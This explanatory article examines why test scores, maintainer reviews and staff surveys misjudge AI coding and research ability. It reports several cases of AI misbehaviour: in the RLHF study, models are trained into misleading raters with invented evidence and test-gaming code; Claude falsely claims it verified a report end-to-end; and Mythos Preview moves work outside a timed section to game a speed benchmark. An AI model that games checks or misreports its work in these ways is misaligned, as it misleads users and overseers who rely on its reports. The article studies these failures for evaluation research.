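| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
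| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The difference is large for all but the oldest model, and about sixfold for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exact minutes are not very reliable, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so the researchers had to extrapolate beyond the tasks they had, and because two minutes is too short for a meaningful programming task.

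### What the tests got wrong, and what reviewers got wrong

A person who used the test scores to measure usable work would have overestimated it by 24 points, or 35 without the adjustment. The gap shows that a visible sign of success misleads anyone who relies on it alone. It can't be evidence that expert review misleads people, because the maintainers' careful review is the standard the test scores are compared against.

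Neither study asked anyone to estimate how useful the agents were, so neither measured a perception gap. But programmers also see passing tests every day, and someone who gives a job to an agent may consider it finished when the tests pass, although the corrections come later. METR suggests that this makes the slowdown in its 2025 trial slightly less surprising.

The 68% baseline is evidence about the reviewers, because the maintainers turned down about fifteen of the 47 human changes even though the projects had already accepted all of them. Some projects' standards may have risen since, and reviewing old code without the usual checks is harder. But maintainers also seem to disagree about finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to mergeable. No two maintainers reviewed the same change, so the study can't show how often they would have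 disagreed.

An older experiment did collect several opinions on the same code. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. In it, 35 professional developers judged 189 bug fixes, with five judging each fix. All five agreed on 118, or 62%. Unanimity among five people is a demanding standard. If each had a one-in-eleven chance of departing from the rest, all five would agree about 62% of the time. These developers didn't maintain the projects and judged only whether a fix was correct, and judgments of style probably vary more.

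One maintainer's refusal is weak evidence that a particular change is bad, but chance disagreements largely cancel out over a few hundred reviews. Any bias shared by all four maintainers would remain, and four people are too few to rule out such a bias.

### Was the gap growing?

In the March study, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance. The standard error is 5.5 points, so chance could fairly easily produce a difference that large. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when the researchers leave out GPT-5 and keep only models that were the best available at release.

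The three projects don't agree either:

| | Average gap | Change in the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18 points | −12 points |
| Sphinx | 23 points | +21 points |
| pytest | 43 points | +24 points |

All three projects show a gap, but it seems to have shrunk in scikit-learn and grown in the other two. METR treats the trend as suggestive at most.

From the same five models, Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws the much bolder conclusion that language models hadn't become better programmers for over a year. It fits a rising line and a constant to four of the models, uses each to predict the fifth, and repeats this for every model. The constant predicted acceptance better, with an error score of 0.0100 against 0.0129 for the line (lower is better).

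Five data points are too few to show that the models aren't improving. When the first or last model is left out, the line has to extrapolate from four noisy values, so a constant can easily predict better even if the models are improving. People who discussed *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong also objected to the choice of models, since three of the five were mid-sized Sonnet models rather than their makers' strongest ones. They pointed out that the data stop just before Claude Opus 4.5, which many users considered a clear step up. The post acknowledges that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for newer models.

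### Models from 2026

The closest thing to a newer measurement is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote problems and grading criteria for projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. An automated grader applies the criteria, using tests for behaviour and a language model for qualities such as readability.

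Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse any change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and other solutions earn points for the criteria they meet.

In one task, a model has to send every warning in a program through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. A user would see the same text, so a test that compared only the text would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had decided that code with this flaw should not be merged.

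| Model | Version and date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0, all 150 tasks, June 2026 | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0, 100 hardest tasks, June 2026 | 34.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0, 50 hardest tasks, June 2026 | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1, October 2026 | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.1, October 2026 | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0, October 2026 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, October 2026 | 42.8% |

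The October figures come from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The version 1.1 scores probably refer to the 100 hardest tasks, the set charted in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. If so, the best score on those tasks rose from 34% to 55% in under five months. Cognition revised the benchmark in between, so the size of the rise is approximate, but it strongly suggests that models have kept getting better at writing acceptable code. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and more blockers, which explains why the same models score lower on it.

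These scores cannot be compared with METR's acceptance rates, because they measure weighted credit rather than the share of changes accepted, and no maintainer reads the models' solutions one by one. Cognition also reports no human baseline. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because closer checking found flaws in the original. Some human changes that maintainers accepted might therefore fail too. A score of 45% could mean that a model falls well short of ordinary practice, or that the criteria are stricter than ordinary practice.

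### One attempt and no feedback

METR's agents had one attempt at each problem and got no feedback from reviewers, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. The 47 human changes were finished versions that the projects had already approved, so comparing them with an agent's first draft is unfair to the agent. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems with style and project conventions.

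In practice, a maintainer who wants better variable names will write a comment, and the agent can fix them within minutes. The study can't show how many rounds the agents would have needed or how much of a maintainer's time each round would have taken. METR suggests measuring how long people and agents each take to produce a finished change, which would bring the comparison closer to what matters to a project.

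Maintainers merge most of the agent-written changes submitted on GitHub, according to records of infrastructure code. People there can choose which changes to submit and can have them revised. The March study measured first drafts of different work, so both results can be true.

Even merged code can have faults. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five agents and 5,044 from humans in the same projects. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of the human changes needed one, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The same agent supplied the fix in seven out of ten cases, so people didn't do all the extra work, although someone may still have had to notice the fault and review the repair.

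Maintainers may also approve a change when nobody has checked that it does what it claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes by agents that were meant to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. Of the 28 changes whose tests could be compared, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests couldn't have shown a speedup. A quick approval can mislead people as a passed test can, because the reviewer may never have checked the property that matters.

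### Tests that reject good code

The March study treats tests as too lenient, but tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

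In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three because the original programmer had fixed all three together.

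The 59.4% figure covers only problems that OpenAI's model had trouble with, and the 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full benchmark. Suppose the tests for each of those 82 had wrongly rejected a correct fix from METR's models, and maintainers would have accepted those fixes as often as they accepted test-passing ones. Adjusted acceptance would then rise by nearly 10 points, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 15. That assumption is generous, and METR's own check of failing changes suggests a much smaller correction. Repairing the tests would also raise the models' test scores, so a better benchmark would not necessarily have a smaller gap.

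Flawed tests can also inflate scores if a model has seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. The tests for one problem required an option called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the option from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, instead.

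It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken as well. Its reviewers found that some tests were too strict and others checked too little of the requested feature. For 9.4% of all tasks, checking too little was the problem they named most often. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken tasks, where passing proves little.

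Wu and colleagues collect more direct evidence of lenient tests. In one audit, researchers took 877 AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's selected tests and ran all of the projects' available tests on them. This showed that 68 were wrong. The researchers also generated new inputs and found that 260 of the fixes behaved differently from the human-written ones. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the problem description didn't make clear what the program should do.

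Adding tests to a benchmark can catch more faulty code, but the new tests may also reject correct fixes. *SWE-ABS* (Wu et al., 2026) generated extra tests for code that the existing ones never ran and for mistakes that they let through. The researchers inspected all 500 problems, found 53 with new tests that depended on how the human fix happened to work, and removed or rewrote those tests. The improved set still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed, or about 20%. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, but the figure suggests that many fixes counted as correct were not.

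### When the standard moves

Whether code is acceptable depends on the project. All of METR's reviews concerned large, long-lived projects, where documentation and consistent style save work for hundreds of contributors. In the LessWrong discussion, one programmer described merging every AI-written change to a personal project and dealing with problems later, which produced worse code but was faster. A maintainer of scikit-learn would refuse some of that code for good reasons that don't apply to a program with one user.

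Large projects may also relax their standards as agents write and review more of the code. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development rather than to the agents.

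If maintainers are becoming more lenient, they could accept more AI-written changes in a few years even if the code hasn't improved. METR's baseline offers a way to detect this, because more lenient maintainers would also accept more than 68% of the same 47 human-written changes, provided they didn't recognise them.

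## Relying on people's own estimates to supervise and assess AI

AI companies use people's approval to train models as well as to judge them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the company trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If people rate bad answers highly, the model learns to produce bad answers.

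### From a wrong estimate to a wrong reward

The programmers in METR's 2025 trial were experts in their own code and used AI for many hours, yet they thought it sped them up when it slowed them down. Suppose a company asked programmers like them to rate two assistants on the same repair. The first asks tiresome questions before it starts, and the repair takes 45 minutes. The second starts writing at once but needs a lot of correction, so the repair takes 60 minutes but feels like less work. A programmer who goes by that feeling will prefer the slower assistant. If the company trains its AI on ratings like hers, the AI will come to feel more helpful without saving more time, and the perception gap will grow.

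The problem could be worse for longer jobs. A programmer can compare a two-hour repair with hundreds she has done by hand, but someone who supervises an agent on a month of research may have nothing similar to compare it with.

The main reply is that estimating time saved and judging finished work are different skills. A programmer estimating the time saved has to imagine how long the repair would have taken without AI, but she can judge the repair itself by reading the code and running it. People can evidently find faults in the work even when they misjudge the time saved. The programmers in the trial rejected more than half of Cursor's suggestions while overestimating how much time it saved them, and the maintainers in METR's later study turned down many changes that had passed the tests.

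That reply only applies to faults that inspection reveals. In the security experiment, programmers who used AI rated their code as safer than programmers without AI rated theirs, although it was no more secure. Inspection also takes time, and a company that needs thousands of ratings may allow only a few minutes for each.

To link the two kinds of judgment, researchers would have to test both in the same people. They could measure each person's perception gap over many randomly assigned tasks, then ask that person to approve or reject AI answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong. If the people with the largest gaps also approved the most wrong answers, a large gap would be a sign of poor supervision. In a more direct experiment, researchers would train one assistant on users' ratings and another on recorded completion times, then compare how long people take with each.

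### Raters who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training models on people's approval affects the people who give it. They used two small models that are now long outdated. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. For each task, the raters judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more when they judged correctly. For the reading task, the researchers tried training with people's judgments of similar arguments and, separately, with general preferences from Chatbot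 Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers.

| | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Training hardly increased how often the models' answers were correct. With the first kind of reading training, the raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they were not putting in less effort.

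After training, the reading model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on tests they wrote themselves. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests, while the untrained model's typically failed the first.

The programming result calls for some caution because the training used no human ratings. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, to imitate students in a pilot, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. The model learned to write code that passed shallow checks. When they rewarded code that was actually correct, the models improved and misled people far less, so the flawed reward seems to have been the cause.

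This experiment weakens the reply about finished work, since the raters had an answer in front of them and did not have to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI. However, they had only three minutes with a long passage, and a maintainer inspects a change to her own project much more carefully. The results show that training models on people's approval can make people worse at judging the models' answers, but the size of the effect in these models is weak evidence of its size in current ones.

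Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) includes more recent examples from its own staff's work with far stronger models. One user asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report. Claude said it had verified the work "end-to-end", but it had never run the report, which failed when the user ran it. Another user kept objecting during a review of a service failure that details didn't add up, and by Claude's own count, three of those objections exposed real mistakes.

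These users supervised well, but a list of errors that users caught can't include the ones they missed. In a less comforting example from the April card for Mythos Preview, a user found four errors in a technical tutorial that Claude had written and kept finding errors after asking for fact-checks twice, and nobody knows how many remained.

Companies can't solve this problem just by timing work instead of asking people for their opinions. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to make a training program run faster, the model in some attempts moved the work outside the timed section, so the timer recorded little more than the time needed to look up a finished answer. Anthropic left such attempts out of the final scores and had people check the best results by hand, so in this case human inspection corrected the measurement.

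### Sixteen people and a safety threshold

Safety assessments also rely directly on people's estimates when an AI company asks its staff how much AI speeds up their research. The concern is that this speedup could create a feedback loop, with each model helping to build the next one faster. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which a model reaches if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one.

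Anthropic used to rule this out with a set of research tasks, but its recent models beat the best human results on almost all of them. The company now relies much more on its experience using the models, including what its staff report.

| Model | People asked | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Claude models | Engineers and researchers | Claude used in 60% of their work, 50% more productive |
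| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Gains from 30% to 700%, average 152% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 | Median of about four times the output |

Anthropic relied mainly on the survey on Opus 4.6 when it argued in February 2026 that the model couldn't automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that argument inadequate. The crucial survey question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the surrounding tools, the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 1% and those who put it at 45% would have given the same answer.

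Five of the sixteen people first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Following up on only the worrying answers can also bias a survey, because mistakes in the reassuring ones stay uncorrected.

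METR cited its own productivity trial as a reason to doubt that the answers from Anthropic's staff were well calibrated. If the staff were as optimistic as the programmers in that trial, they would overstate what the model could do, and the danger would be smaller than it looked. But the survey's wording encouraged them to understate the model's abilities. Its opening described the survey as one of the main inputs for "ruling out" the threshold or confirming it, and the key table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". The trial is a reason to distrust the answers, but it doesn't show whether they were too high or too low.

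METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%.

Anthropic's next survey, on Mythos Preview, had only two more respondents than the previous one. One respondent thought the model could already replace a junior colleague, and four others saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the staff, as the numbers had in the previous survey, but it didn't hold those discussions.

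### Why four times the output can be less than twice the progress

The fourfold figure from the March 2026 poll is the staff's estimate of their own output, while Anthropic's statement in the June card that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling refers to its overall pace of progress. Output can grow faster than progress because progress also depends on computing power. A researcher who has four times as many ideas still has to test them on the same machines, and each further improvement tends to be harder to find. The staff's gains were also greatest in engineering work, while choosing what to research had sped up less.

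The forecaster at Redwood Research offers a simple way to calculate the effect. Suppose that everyone works S times as fast and computing power stays the same. About two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one third from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Then

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × S^a + ⅓

The exponent a describes how much research depends on people rather than on computing power. The forecaster's best guess is 0.55, but he finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies the formula to three estimates of S.

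| How much faster the staff work | a = 0.3 | a = 0.55 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (the forecaster's guess) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2.5 times (Kwa's estimate) | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 4 times (the staff's median) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |

Taken at face value, the staff's answer implies a doubling only in the bottom right corner, so the two statements can both be true, but only by a small margin. Anthropic thinks the margin is much larger. It estimated in April that a doubling would need gains about ten times larger than its staff reported. In this formula, that would require an exponent of about 0.25, which is below the forecaster's whole range. He thinks a speedup of about 5.3 times would be enough for a doubling.

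Anthropic discounts the staff's answer because many people may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR had found that developers overestimated AI's benefit. If the staff also overestimated it, the company's conclusion would be more secure, since the actual gain would be further below the threshold.

However, another part of the argument depends on people's judgment of what AI contributed. Anthropic combines many test results into one capability score, and with Mythos Preview that score rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison starts. Anthropic attributes this to human research, and its most direct evidence is interviews in which the people involved said AI had given them no significant help. They had to judge what they would have achieved without AI, a kind of question people answer badly. Someone who has stopped noticing AI's help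 could easily underestimate it.

In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported several major research contributions that the model had supposedly made by itself. When Anthropic checked these claims, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in nature. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. This is a rare case of a company comparing impressions of AI's benefit with the record. Anthropic acknowledges that it concentrated on positive claims, so the check couldn't have revealed contributions that staff had overlooked.

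The evidence was somewhat better by June. Mythos 5 scored about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had, with no sign of further acceleration. METR tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged it "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. However, the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities.

Anthropic's next risk report came out on August 14. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs that models' ability to do research by themselves was accelerating. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5.

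### Eight times the code

Kwa tried to estimate the gain without asking anyone how productive they felt. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per person as in 2021–2024. If a researcher used to spend a share β of her time coding, and her code output rises by a factor M while her other work stays the same, then under a standard economic model

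total output with AI ÷ total output before = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, this gives 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The result depends heavily on that choice, since a β of 0.3 would give 1.9 and a β of 0.7 would give 4.3.

The estimate is much less sensitive to how easily code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers have little reason to write more of it, so coding must have sped up a great deal to explain eight times the volume. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, coding would be 23 times as fast and take up 17% of their time, and total output would be 2.75 times as high. With an elasticity of 2, coding would be only 4.8 times as fast but take up 83% of their time, and total output would be 2.91 times as high. The differences in speed and time share nearly cancel out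 because M, the multiple by which code volume grew, happens to be close to 7.4.

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten programmers with usable data added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 to adjust for the extra lines gives about 4.4 times as much code.

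Researchers also have AI write programs they would never bother to write by hand. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. If such code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, counting its lines equally inflates the estimate.

| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Total output, if β = 0.5 |
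|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| AI needs 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| AI needs 1.5 times as many lines, and about half of the code has very little value | About 2.5 times | 1.6 times |

The last row uses figures from Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, who commented on a draft. Rush finds it plausible that AI doubles a single researcher's output, but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric and that with figures like these "the argument falls apart". The row's result of 1.6 is close to the Redwood forecaster's guess of 1.55, although the two calculations have little in common.

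Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the increase. At the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, output per person was already 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones. He adds that his calculation leaves out any speedup from AI in work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the first estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His overall estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

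Even this method depends on people's sense of what AI is good for. The model assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, so the amount of code they choose to write shows what it is worth. If they write more code because it has become fun, or because they overestimate how much AI helps with it, the extra code doesn't bring a matching gain. Kwa acknowledges this problem and cites METR's trial as a reason to take it seriously, though he thinks that result is partly due to inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff.

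Anthropic has data that could settle some of these questions, such as how its researchers now divide their time and how the lengths of human-written and AI-written code compare for similar jobs. Redwood Research's forecaster has asked AI companies to publish the exact wording of their surveys and how long people spent answering, and would prefer an outside group to run them. Anthropic has published some of its internal measures but finds it hard to be fully open about them for competitive reasons.
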